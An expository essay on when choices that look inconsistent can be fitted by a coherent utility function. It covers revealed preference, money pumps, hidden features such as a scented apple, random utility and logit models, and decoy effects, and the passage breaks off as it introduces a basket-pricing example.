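# When inconsistent-looking choices fit a coherent utility function: preferences over details the observer cannot see

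## Utility functions, consistent choice and what an observer records

Economists and decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each option a number such that the agent prefers the option with the higher number. Researchers can't observe this function directly, so they usually infer it from choices. Suppose an observer records that a woman chose an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday. If the options are simply "apple" and "orange", no utility function can represent her as strictly preferring what she chose on both days, because the apple would need a higher number than the orange on Monday and a lower one on Tuesday.

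Several things could explain the two entries. She may like the fruits equally and pick on a whim. Her tastes may have changed overnight, or she may have reached into the wrong bowl. Tuesday's apple may also have had a bruise, and she may dislike bruised apples, but the observer doesn't record bruises. The bruise would then be a *hidden feature*, meaning a property of an option, or of the agent's own state, that affects the choice and is missing from the observer's records. One utility function would fit her choices on both days, as long as it gave separate values to unbruised apples, bruised apples and oranges.

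Preferences over details the observer cannot see sometimes do explain choices that look inconsistent, but people can also use this explanation to excuse any choice at all. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions and depends largely on what counts as an option.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one item above another. The ranking always covers a specified set of alternatives, and in most applications no two of them can hold at once. Theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the relation "at least as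 good as" must be transitive too.

Completeness rules out being unable to compare two options, which is easy to mistake for indifference. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of an apple and an orange, whose qualities differ, so you might be unable to compare them and neither prefer one nor be indifferent. If one fruit is made slightly worse, an indifferent chooser will prefer the other, while a chooser with a gap in her preferences may still be unable to rank them. So another possibility is that the woman with the two notebook entries has no ranking of apples and oranges.

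Preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. Infinite sets need a further condition. For a finite set, one such function assigns each option the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If she prefers apples to pears and pears to oranges, apples get 3, pears 2 and oranges 1. The numbers 100, 7 and −4 would work just as well, since only their order matters. Preferences are *coherent* over a stated set of options if some utility function over that set can represent them.

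Earlier economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, and held that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Over the first half of the twentieth century, economists reversed the order of explanation, treating preference as the basic notion and utility as a construction that reflects it.

The best-known construction of this kind is due to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. Their options are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of an orange. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a version for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, which rests on four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are two of them. Independence requires, roughly, that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, she still does after someone mixes both with the same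 third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. If her preferences meet all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that she finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

Σ p(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)·u(o),

where p(o) and q(o) are the probabilities of outcome o under L and M. Each side is an *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

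Set u(apple) = 1 and u(orange) = 0, and suppose she is indifferent between a pear for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of an orange. Then u(pear) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The relative sizes of the differences in utility now carry some information, since the step from orange to pear (0.7) is more than twice the step from pear to apple (0.3). The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

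Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function u can represent any preferences that meet their axioms. The preferences come first, and u summarises them. Someone who meets the axioms need not calculate expected utility or even know that u exists. The theorem does not guarantee that any actual person meets the axioms.

### From choices back to preferences

An observer can see an agent's choices but not its preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted that definition, though they still infer preferences from choices. A *revealed preference* is a preference inferred from what an agent chose when other options were available. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone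 2024) gives the usual definition, in which x is strictly revealed preferred to y if the agent chooses only x when offered just x and y.

The standard test of consistency for such data is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, an agent who chooses A when B is available does not choose B when A is available, unless she is indifferent between them. The entries for Monday and Tuesday violate the axiom if the options are "apple" and "orange" and the woman is not indifferent.

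The weak axiom matters because of a result that Schenone calls foundational. An agent's choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking explains them all, meaning she always chooses the highest-ranked option available. The result assumes a finite set of options and a record of what she would choose from every possible menu. Real observers have much less data, so they can miss inconsistencies when they test the axiom. Suppose they have seen only three choices: A over B, B over C, and C over A. No two of these menus share two options, so the choices don't violate the weak axiom, yet no ranking fits them. If she is then offered all three options together, any choice will violate the axiom, because she has already rejected each option in favor of another.

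An observer who offers only pairs of options can also miss inconsistencies that appear in larger menus. Schenone describes a customer at a fruit shop whose choices from pairs give a consistent ranking, with apples first, bananas and kiwis tied, and dates last. But when offered all four fruits, the customer is willing to choose either apples or dates.

### The money pump

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they can cost the agent money for nothing. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns her to her starting point with less money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She walks into a shop with A.

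- She swaps A for C and has paid 10 cents.
- She swaps C for B and has paid 20 cents.
- She swaps B for A and has paid 30 cents.

She holds the stamp she started with, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she can compare packages of stamps and money, and that each swap she prefers is still worth a non-zero payment to her, whatever has happened so far.

An obvious reply is that if she knows all three offers are coming, she can see that accepting B means ending up with A and less money. That is worse than keeping C, so she stops after the first swap. Gustafsson accepts this reply to the simple pump but builds another, the "upfront" pump, in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The dealer first offers to let her pay a little and keep A. If she declines, he offers B in exchange for A, and if she declines that too, he offers C in exchange for A. She knows the whole sequence in advance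 and works back from the end. At the last offer she would take C, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus a small payment, and since she prefers A to B by some margin, she pays. Looking ahead has led her to pay for A, which she could have kept for free by declining every offer.

Both pumps depend on the stamp at the end being the same as the stamp at the start. In a thought experiment, the author can stipulate this. An observer of real trades has only a record that lists "stamp A" both times, which doesn't establish that the stamps are the same.

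### The agent's distinctions and the observer's labels

*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives an example of an observer who has the wrong options in mind. Someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically, and chooses A because they always take the file on top, ignoring what is in the files. The observer might infer that the chooser prefers A.

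Let X be the set of options as the agent distinguishes them, where the *agent's distinctions* are the differences to which the agent's choices respond. Let Y be the set of *observer's labels*, the categories in which the observer records options. A map f sends each x in X to its label f(x) in Y, and the utility function u assigns a number to each member of X. In the file example, X has four members (A on top, A below, B on top, B below), Y has two (A and B), and f discards the position. The utility u is 1 for the options on top and 0 for those below.

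If u is constant within each label, each label has a single utility, and the choices recorded in Y are exactly those of an agent who maximises utility over the labels. If u varies within a label, the record may be misleading. As long as the pile stays alphabetical, the observer sees A win every time and arrives at a consistent but false account. If the pile is shuffled, the same chooser may take A one day and B the next. Where any pairing can come up, the record can show both "P over Q" and "Q over P" exactly when the best thing labelled P has higher utility than the worst thing labelled Q, and the best Q has higher utility than the worst P. Variation too small to make the two labels' utilities overlap never produces a reversal.

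Cycles can arise in the same way. Suppose the stamp collector starts with a torn copy of A. It has utility 0 for her, C has 1, B has 2 and a perfect copy of A has 3, and each step up is worth more than 10 cents to her. She trades the torn A for C, then C for B, then B for the perfect A, and pays 30 cents in total. The dealer's ledger has the same entries as in the earlier money pump, but she has ended up with a better copy of A at a price she was glad to pay.

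The difference between two members of X need not be physical. In *When x Becomes xү*, Hudík imagines two identical paintings, one of which the buyer believes to be a forgery. For most purposes they are different options, whether or not the belief is true. Hudík represents each option as a list of the characteristics the chooser perceives, drops those the chooser pays no attention to, and counts two options as the same if the remaining lists are equal. An observer who attends to other characteristics will sort the options differently.

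The members of X can also specify the agent's own condition, as in "apple, while hungry". *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013) uses pairs of an option and a context, where the context may include background music or whether the agent is drunk. Some pairs are never alternatives in the same choice, such as "apple, while hungry" and "orange, while full", so choices don't directly constrain how their utilities compare.

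*Money-Pump Arguments* defines a *final outcome* as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about", and Gustafsson's requirements of rationality apply to preferences over prospects of such outcomes. In the notation above, they apply to X. An observer who finds a cycle in Y can call the agent incoherent only by assuming that the labels leave out nothing the agent cares about. Every verdict of incoherence therefore presupposes a list of outcomes, whether or not it is written down. Dietrich and List make a similar complaint about classical choice theory, which takes the options as given and so tacitly includes a hypothesis about how the agent tells them apart. Coarse labels are often good enough. *Reply to Hausman* grants that it may be perfectly fine to ignore a dependence on context that has no bearing on what one wants to explain or predict.

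### Existence, discovery and awareness

It helps to ask separately whether some utility function fits an agent's choices, whether an observer can find that function, and whether the agent is aware of it.

Whether a utility function fits the choices depends on how finely X may distinguish between options. Hudík concludes that choice data alone can never reject the hypothesis that the agent is maximising, since the observer may always have misdescribed the options. That is true if nothing limits how the options can be redescribed, but then it is easy to show that some utility function fits.

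Finding the right function is harder, because different versions of X can produce the same record. With the alphabetical pile, "prefers candidate A" and "prefers the top file" fit every choice equally well, and they predict different choices only when someone changes the order. So the observer needs either a test like the shuffle or some view about how the agent sees the options. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists cannot avoid such views, and that their models must include both how a person perceives the objects and what the person mentally prefers. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes less. It argues that a revealed preference theorist must accept a limited mentalism about which options the agent is choosing between, but can still treat preference itself as a matter of behaviour.

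Hudík does not assume that people classify their options consciously, so a chooser may respond to a difference without *conscious access* to it, meaning that she cannot notice and report what her choice depended on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can interpret behaviour as choice even in agents without states of mind, such as machines, plants and institutions, but their preferences are then only reconstructions from that behaviour. Even a person with a clear idea of what she wants may not recognise her wants in the utility function that fits her choices. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who, because of a fault in his "operating system", always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, but the utility function that represents them ranks his options in the reverse order of his happiness.

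## Trading apples and oranges

In 2014 a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, turned to what an incoherent choice between an apple and an orange would look like. The discussion began with *Against utility functions*, a post by a user named Qiaochu, who wanted people to stop using utility functions to discuss human ethics. One reader objected that any consistent set of preferences that respects probability must have the structure of a utility function. Qiaochu replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has many hidden assumptions that fail in practice, such as that an agent can compute utilities in time to make a decision.

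Another commenter doubted that people are trying to maximise anything, and gave the example of an agent that violates the axioms by making deals that leave it with an apple rather than an orange in one situation and the reverse in another. In the commenter's view, this shows only that the agent decides differently in different situations. To call the behaviour bad, a critic has to add something, such as a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it had at the start.

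A reply questioned whether the example violated the axioms. An agent of the kind the theorem describes has preferences over whole histories of the world, so an observer can't compare having an apple with having an orange without considering everything that follows. Another reply pointed out that someone might want an orange after eating an apple and an apple after eating an orange. The commenter conceded the point. The example was meant to describe an agent whose preferences between the fruits violated the axioms, but the commenter was "unsure of what real-life situations really would violate the axioms."

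In *Money-Pump Arguments*, an agent strictly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y and does not find Y at least as good as X. Under this definition, nobody can strictly prefer an apple to an orange and an orange to an apple at the same time, so a cycle of strict preferences needs at least three options. If an agent pays for swaps in both directions, there must be another explanation. The agent may be responding to a hidden feature, its taste may have changed, or it may always want the fruit it doesn't have.

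According to the reply about appetite, to prove a violation, an observer would have to show that none of the agent's preferences explains why it did this rather than something else it knew it could do. Failing that, the observer could argue that the utility function that fits the behaviour is contrived and would probably fail in other situations. Someone who keeps paying to swap an apple for an orange and back, without eating either, would give the observer "a decent case", unless they were doing it to annoy the other trader.

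Paid trades are a much better test than the original pair of choices. They rule out indifference, because nobody pays to swap two things they like equally. If the person doesn't eat the fruit, their appetite is also less likely to have changed. But the observer still has to know whether the apple the person gets back is the same as the one they gave up.

### Beatriz at the market

A short LessWrong post tells a story about an observer who doesn't know what the chooser cares about. At the market, Alphonso, who prefers grapes to oranges, fills his basket with grapes. Beatriz picks carefully through the fruit and buys some of each. Callisto offers Beatriz a package of grapes for some of her oranges, and she accepts. Soon after, Alphonso sees her trade grapes to Deion for oranges. He tells her that she is being irrational and that someone could exploit her until she had no grocery money left.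 Beatriz answers that she wants fruit that will last more than seven days, so she trades away anything that will spoil sooner.

Alphonso labels the fruit "grapes" or "oranges", while Beatriz distinguishes pieces by how long they will keep. Nothing in the story suggests that she prefers either kind of fruit. If a piece has utility 1 for her when it will last more than a week and 0 otherwise, both trades made her better off.

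The post concludes that an observer cannot verify from an agent's actions that it meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without knowing the domain of its utility function. The domain, written X earlier, is the set of options to which the function assigns numbers.

One commenter asked why it would matter whether an agent is rational if we know nothing about its goals, since rationality is defined in terms of goals. Another pointed out that the story never gives quantities. If Beatriz got more oranges from Deion than she had given to Callisto, freshness isn't needed to explain her trades. Someone also asked how the agent's "ontology", the post's word for how the agent perceives outcomes, differs from its utility function. The ontology corresponds to X and the utility function to u. Beatriz differs from Alphonso in both, since she considers shelf life and doesn't rank grapes above oranges.

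Suppose Beatriz gave Callisto three oranges for a bunch of grapes, then gave Deion a bunch of grapes for three oranges. By Alphonso's labels she is back where she started, and she has lost nothing. A shopper who liked the two fruits equally might make the same trades to be friendly. Alphonso's warning about her grocery budget would apply only if she paid to make the swaps, and in the story she doesn't.

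Alphonso could also check her explanation without learning everything she cares about. If she is telling the truth, she should turn down grapes that will spoil tomorrow and be willing to pay a little to swap old grapes for fresh ones. Alphonso would record that swap as grapes for grapes, and no preference between grapes and oranges could explain why she paid for it.

### The scented apple

The apparent inconsistency is much harder to dismiss when the trades involve payments. Suppose a trader assigns utility 1 to a plain apple, 2 to an orange, and 3 to an apple with a scent that only she can detect. Each cent is worth 0.1 to her, no matter how much she has already paid. She starts with the plain apple, pays a cent to swap it for the orange, and pays another cent to swap the orange for the scented apple.

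| What she holds | Utility of the fruit | Cents paid so far | Utility after payments | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apple | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | Apple |
| Orange | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | Orange |
| Scented apple | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | Apple |

The observer sees her trade an apple for an orange, then the orange for an apple, and lose two cents. If he assigns one utility to all apples, *a*, and one to oranges, *r*, the first trade requires *r* − 0.1 > *a*, and the second requires *a* − 0.1 > *r*. Adding the two gives *a* + *r* − 0.2 > *a* + *r*, which is impossible. The contradiction disappears if the scented apple has its own utility. She has gained 1.8 units of utility, which is worth 18 cents to her.

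The scent explanation implies different future trades from those we would expect of a trader who always wants the fruit she doesn't have, even though it would be easy to make up a scent for anyone who had lost two cents this way.

- **Another orange.** The dealer offers to take the scented apple and a cent in exchange for an orange like the last one. The trader who always wants the other fruit accepts. The trader who detects the scent refuses, and she would want more than 10 cents to make that swap.
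- **An apple for an apple.** Before any trades, the dealer offers the scented apple directly for the plain one. The trader who detects the scent would pay anything less than 20 cents. The other trader sees no reason to pay.
- **Undoing the trades.** After both trades, the dealer offers a plain apple and a two-cent refund in exchange for the scented apple. The trader who detects the scent refuses, because she would go from 2.8 back to 1.0. A trader to whom the two apples are equivalent takes the money.

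The last offer is especially useful because the observer only has to find out whether she thinks the series of trades was worth it, without guessing what the hidden feature is.

She might also be wrong about the scent. The opening post of *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, another LessWrong discussion, suggests that people may hide money pumps from themselves by rationalising equivalent objects as different. Someone who had paid two cents to get back an ordinary apple might sincerely insist that it smelled better. The observer could present ten pairs of apples in random order and ask her to pick out the scented one in each pair by smell alone. If she were guessing, she would get all ten right in about one of every 1,024 such tests. Failing would show that her choices weren't responding to a scent, but not that her preferences were incoherent, since she could be acting on a false belief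 about the apples.

### How many trades can she pay for?

A hidden feature can explain only a limited number of paid trades in a row. Each one must give the trader a fruit with higher utility than the one she gives up, by more than the payment is worth to her. If she makes *k* paid trades and holds x₀, x₁, and so on up to xₖ, then

u(x₀) < u(x₁) < … < u(xₖ).

If the fruits in circulation, including the one she starts with, have *n* distinct utility levels, she can make at most *n* − 1 paid trades. The scented-apple example has three levels, so she can make at most two. This limit holds if her tastes and state stay fixed, the fruits don't change, and she cares only about which fruit she holds and how much money she has.

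An observer who doesn't know what she cares about won't know *n*, but he can count the fruits. There can't be more utility levels than separate objects, so with five fruits in circulation she can make at most four paid trades, no matter what differences she can smell. The person in the forum reply who swaps an apple for an orange and back is using only two fruits, so one paid trade is possible and the second payment exceeds the limit.

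The stamp collector who pays 30 cents to get her own stamp back also breaks the limit, because she makes three paid swaps and three stamps allow at most two.

Counting objects won't help if the dealer has a warehouse full of apples, because each one could be slightly better than the last and the trader could keep paying for a long time. But the total she pays is limited by how much more the best fruit is worth to her than the worst. In the scented-apple example, that difference is 2 units, or 20 cents, so she will spend less than 20 cents on working her way up, however many grades of apple the dealer puts between them.

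Suppose a trader has spent $50 on swaps, one cent at a time. For a hidden feature to explain all 5,000 trades, she must value the apple she now holds at over $50 more than the one she started with. The observer can offer her $50 and an apple like the first one in exchange for her current apple. If she accepts, he can reject the explanation without knowing how the apples differ.

### Getting the same apple back

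The clearest evidence comes from a trader who pays for a series of trades and ends up with the same apple she started with. Her utility would have to rise with every trade yet end where it began, which is impossible if nothing else has changed. The apple still has all its original features, including any scent or bruise that the observer missed. The post about Beatriz is right that an observer can't verify that an agent is rational without knowing the domain of its utility function. But he can rule out a hidden feature of the fruit without knowing the whole domain, as long as he knows that two entries in his record refer to the same apple.

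In practice the dealer would have to keep the original apple and offer it back soon, because the apple will age. He could mark it with a small sticker before the first trade, so that the sticker didn't become a new difference halfway through. He also shouldn't let the trader eat anything between trades.

Buying back the same object can be sensible if the trader's state has changed. One commenter in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* describes a fictional swindler whose schoolmates freely share their sandwiches with him, and who sells the sandwiches back to them later, when they are hungry. Sharing feels good, and buying a sandwich when you're hungry is reasonable. The schoolmates lose money and would have done better to anticipate their hunger, but a utility function that takes hunger into account can give the same sandwich a low value in the morning and a high one at noon.

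The commenter who introduced the apple and orange in 2014 had already run into this problem with another example, which asked why a couple who undress every evening, make love and get dressed again aren't in a money pump. Someone had answered that the couple might happily pay a cent to undress and a cent to dress, because they would have enjoyed themselves in between. The troublesome kind of cycle is one in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A all at the same time. The commenter accepted the distinction but struggled to think of a real case that met it. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* describes similar trouble. Its best candidates after a few months of occasional thought included bank overdraft fees, Weight Watchers and the exploitation of addiction. They all looked like swindles or personal failings, whereas a real money pump should feel like a series of good deals to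 the person caught in it.

The apple can also be treated as a different good each time it comes back. *How Not to be Stupid*, a post that regards people with circular preferences as confused about what they want, writes the loop as a series of numbered states, A₀ < B₁ < C₂ < A₃ < B₄ < …, in which no state repeats. If the agent cares about the number as well as the item, A₃ can have a higher utility than A₀, and no sequence of trades will contradict a utility function.

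Gustafsson considers a similar explanation, in which the agent treats A as different from "A-when-you-could-have-kept-A". He wants to limit which differences count, so that agents can't excuse every choice this way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that an agent may actually pay for a difference that it would be irrational to consider. In the apple case, the observer can at least look for more evidence. If the apple is worth two cents more to the trader simply because a minute has passed, she should be willing to give up almost two cents to receive it a minute later.

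So if an agent keeps paying to get back the same apple in quick succession, a hidden feature of the fruit can't explain its choices. One such purchase is weaker evidence of circular preferences, since people make mistakes and sometimes change their minds. Refusing to buy the apple back is weaker evidence still. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016), a blog post that uses "Dutch book" as another name for the money pump, points out that a real trader remembers what she has just done. People tend to overlook this because they imagine asking a copy of her who won't remember the question. Her preferences might be circular whenever somebody asks about a single pair, but she might also have a rule to stop trading when she notices that she is going in a loop. She would then look just like the trader who stopped because she had got the scented apple.

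The same post points out that choosing between two things you don't have is different from giving up one thing for another. People are often reluctant to part with what they have, sometimes for good reasons, such as being used to it. That reluctance could stop a trader from completing a cycle of trades even if her choices between items she doesn't own were circular.

An observer could avoid this by offering her fresh choices instead of swaps, spread over several weeks so that she forgot her earlier answers. But her tastes might change in those weeks, and if the observer asked sooner, she might remember what she chose. It's hard to see how anyone could fully control for both memory and changing tastes in a person, which makes it easier to reject the hidden-feature explanation than to confirm that her preferences are coherent.

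### What if the agent enjoys trading?

Even an agent that keeps buying back the same apple may have a utility function that fits its behaviour, because it might enjoy the trades themselves. The 2014 reply allows for this with the example of someone who swaps fruit to annoy the other trader. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, one commenter offered habitual gamblers as an example of a money pump, since they would rather have money than not, but would also rather take a losing bet than not. Another answered that gamblers are paying for the gambling, just as someone else might pay for a service. A third complained that you can always explain away a money pump by claiming that the victim gets utility from it.

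The limit of *n* − 1 paid trades doesn't apply under this explanation because the trader gets new enjoyment from each swap, as she would from each cinema ticket she bought, and keeps it when she gives the apple back. Suppose she likes apples and oranges equally and gets 0.3 units of pleasure from any swap. With each cent still worth 0.1 units, she'll pay one or two cents for a swap but not more than three, and she could continue until she got bored or ran out of money.

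That preference is coherent, but it commits the trader to much more than the swaps it was invented to explain. A commenter in the casino discussion pointed out that a rational agent could pay for benefits an observer can't see, and that its behaviour might look exactly like a money pump. Such an agent would also look for cheaper ways to get those benefits. If another dealer offered the same swaps for free, someone who enjoyed swapping would go to him. But so would someone who just wanted the other fruit, so we need to look at other offers to tell the two apart.

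The dealer could offer to swap her apple for an indistinguishable apple. She should pay for that swap too if she enjoys any swap, but not if she just wants whichever fruit she doesn't have.

He could also reverse the direction of the trades. This needs a third fruit, because with two fruits a loop is the same in both directions. Suppose she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. She will pay to go from apple to pear, then to orange, then back to apple, but she won't pay to go from apple to orange. Someone who likes all three equally and enjoys swapping will pay to trade in either direction.

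Finally, the dealer could offer to sell her the whole loop of ten swaps in advance for ten cents, telling her that she will end up with her own apple. With the numbers above, the swaps give her 3 units of pleasure and cost her 1 unit of money, so she should accept. A trader who cares only about the fruit and money she ends up with would decline, since she would have the same apple and ten cents less. The dealer has to make the offer before the swaps, because afterwards a trader who enjoyed them has already had the pleasure and would be as happy as anyone to take her ten cents back.

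A different test would apply to someone who swaps fruit to annoy the dealer. If a vending machine replaced the dealer, that person should lose interest in swapping.

If the trader fails all these tests, one could still say that she enjoys exactly the swaps she pays for. A utility function can represent that, but it would be the contrived kind that the 2014 reply warned about. Each new refusal would need a new exception, and we could never use the explanation to predict her next choice.

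Some gamblers seem to pass the test of whether they would buy the whole loop in advance. One commenter's mother occasionally takes $40 to a casino and bets it all on slot machines, five cents at a time. About one time in four, she comes home with more than she took. She expects to lose money, isn't upset when she does, and goes because she finds it relaxing. It would be odd to call this a money pump, since she knows the likely cost beforehand and thinks the outing is worth it.

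Gamblers who want to quit but can't are harder to explain this way. One commenter suggested that such a person contains several agents with different goals. Another objected that two people, one preferring A and the other B, would trade until neither could do better and then stop. The inner conflict would have to work differently from ordinary trade to keep a gambler cycling through the same choices.

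The 2014 discussion considered the similar case of a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. One commenter thought he always wanted both intimacy and freedom, and noticed whichever he was missing. The commenter suggested that his preferences were in conflict if he would take a pill to stop himself switching. Someone else pointed out that the pill would leave him permanently single or permanently in his current relationship, and that he might reasonably refuse both, whether or not switching did him any good. That person proposed asking whether he could do better just by acting differently, with his preferences and options held fixed.

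The closest thing to a real money pump in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* is open to the same question. A commenter had heard of an acquaintance who would buy a new games console, realise he could no longer pay his rent, and sell it for much less than he had paid. A few months later he would do much the same again. Other users put this down to poor budgeting or a short planning horizon. He could also be seen as paying for a little time with a new console. But if that was all he wanted, he could have borrowed or rented one and lost less money.

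## Shoppers: product features missing from the data

A dealer who suspects a money pump can mark an apple, reverse the trades or offer a refund. Economists who study supermarket purchases can rarely do any of this. Their data show what people bought and what it cost, but leave out much of what the buyers could see or smell. The usual remedy, which dates from the 1970s, is to treat the missing information as a random quantity in each buyer's utility function.

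### Random utility

In a *random utility model*, the utility of an option has two parts:

U = V + ε

V is the part an analyst can work out from recorded features, such as price, and ε (epsilon) covers everything else. The buyer takes the option with the highest U. Since the analyst doesn't know ε, he can predict only how often each option will have the highest U.

The shopper may be completely predictable. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire explain in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions* that random utility models assume a decision-maker who can discriminate perfectly between the options and an analyst with incomplete information. Other models, including one the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, treat the decision itself as random, so even someone who knew everything about the problem couldn't be sure what the person would choose. Luce's rule leads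 to the same formula for choice frequencies as the most popular random utility model. When a record of choices fits that formula, the analyst therefore can't tell from it whether the shopper is acting at random or the data are incomplete.

In 1977 the economist Charles Manski identified four reasons why a deterministic buyer might look random to an analyst:

- **Unrecorded attributes of the options.** The shop's data don't include how crisp the apples were.
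- **Unrecorded characteristics of the buyer.** She was hungrier on Tuesday, or her tastes differ from those of other people in the same income bracket.
- **Measurement errors.** The cashier entered the wrong variety.
- **Proxy variables.** The analyst used the average price of apples that week because he didn't have the price she paid.

Crispness and hunger are hidden features. But a shopper who cares only about variety and price can also look inconsistent if either is recorded wrongly, because the cashier made a mistake or the recorded price is only approximate.

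### Six apples in ten days

Suppose a shopper buys one piece of fruit a day. An orange always has utility 1 for her. An apple has utility 2 when it is crisp and 0 when it is soft, and she can tell which by touching it. The apples are crisp on 60% of days, so she buys an apple on those days and an orange on the rest. The analyst sees only whether she bought an apple or an orange.

To get from these frequencies to utilities, he has to assume something about ε. The *logit* model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed for this kind of data in the 1970s, assumes that the ε of each option is independent of the others and follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. With the usual choice of units, this gives

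P(apple) = e^V(apple) / (e^V(apple) + e^V(orange)).

If P(apple) is 0.6, then V(apple) − V(orange) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The analyst would conclude that apples are slightly better for her than oranges and that the remaining variation in her choices is noise.

The gap is 1 when the apples are crisp and −1 when they are soft, so it is never 0.41, and it averages 0.2. If a crisp apple were worth 1.1 to her and a soft one −10, she would make the same choices and the analyst would still get 0.41, even though the apple would now be worse than the orange by 4.34 units on average. His estimate is just how often she buys apples, converted into units that depend on how much he assumed ε varies.

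This matters when the price changes. With the original numbers, if the price of apples rose by an amount worth 0.5 units to her, she would keep buying them on the same days. If the increase were worth more than 1 unit, she would stop buying them. A logit model in which a higher price lowers the utility of apples would incorrectly predict that she buys them less and less often as the price rises, though that might be a good description of a thousand shoppers with different limits.

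The analyst could measure crispness for a few weeks to find out whether it explains her choices. If it does, she'll take the apple on every crisp day and on no soft day. If she takes it 60% of the time on both kinds of day, he should look for another explanation.

The logit assumptions about ε are also doubtful. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews evidence that the unrecorded part of utility is unlikely to be independent of the recorded part, and that its spread probably varies between people and even for one person over time. Several options may also share hidden features. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire give the example of a commuter choosing among three equally fast routes, two of which are the same road except for a short stretch. Logit gives each route a probability of one third. We would expect closer to 50% for the separate route and 25% for each of the others, because whatever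 the commuter likes or dislikes about the shared road affects both. *Nested logit* models allow similar options to share part of their ε. The probability of the separate route is then 1/(1 + 2^μ), which rises from one third if the two similar routes share nothing unrecorded (μ = 1) to one half if they share everything (μ = 0).

### Adding a pear

One prediction holds for any distribution of ε. Suppose the shop starts to sell pears as well. On the 40% of days when the shopper prefers the orange to the apple, she still does, so she won't buy the apple. On the other 60%, she'll buy it only if she also prefers it to the pear. The share of days on which she buys an apple can therefore stay at 60% or fall, but can't rise:

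P(apple beats orange and pear) ≤ P(apple beats orange).

Economists call this condition *regularity*. It holds as long as the hidden features don't depend on the menu, but in a real shop they might depend on it. If pears come on the same lorry as fresh apples, the apples may be crisp on nine out of ten days when pears are on sale. Even if she prefers the pear on one of those nine days, she'll take the apple on the other eight, and its share will rise from 60% to 80%. The analyst's data then violate regularity even though her preferences are coherent.

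Experimenters can rule out the lorry by deciding at random who sees which menu. Psychologists have done this with *decoys*, options that are clearly worse than one of the others. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered one group a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When a second group could also choose a less attractive pen, 2% took that one and 46% took the elegant pen. Each group had just over 100 people, so the standard error of the ten-point difference is about 6.6 points, and the difference could still be chance.

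Dan Ariely describes a much larger difference in *Predictably Irrational* (2008), one that chance can't plausibly explain. He asked MIT students to choose between a web subscription to a magazine for $59 and a combined print and web subscription for $125, and 32% chose the combined one. When the menu also had a print-only subscription for $125, nobody chose print-only, and 84% chose the combined one.

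These results count against any random utility model in which hidden features don't depend on the menu, but a violation of regularity doesn't prove that people's preferences are incoherent. People may have learned something about the products from the extra option. A poor pen gives them an idea of what pens are usually like, and the print-only price suggests that the print edition is worth $125. If this is why they switched, the effect should disappear among people who already know the products well.

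Limited attention could also make choices look inconsistent. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) describes choosers who first narrow the menu to the options they'll consider and then take the best of those. If a chooser doesn't consider her favourite option, she'll end up with something worse, and her choices can violate the random utility model even though her preferences haven't changed. For example, a shopper who overlooks apples unless they are next to pears might buy more apples when pears are available.

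It is unclear how much decoys matter outside experiments. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found the decoy effect mostly when each feature of a product was described by a number, such as a durability score. The effect didn't typically occur when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Violations can also be small. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) analyzes data from an experiment in which participants chose from each set of lotteries six times. Their choices nearly, but not exactly, fit a random utility model.

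### Baskets and prices

Most shoppers buy several things at once, and prices change between visits, which gives the analyst another way to look for contradictions. If someone buys one basket when she could have had another for less, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends the weak axiom to chains of these comparisons. If a chain ranks basket A above basket B, then A must not have been cheaper than B when she bought B.

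Two shoppers each buy fruit on two days. One is Lena, whose purchases come from an example in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025).

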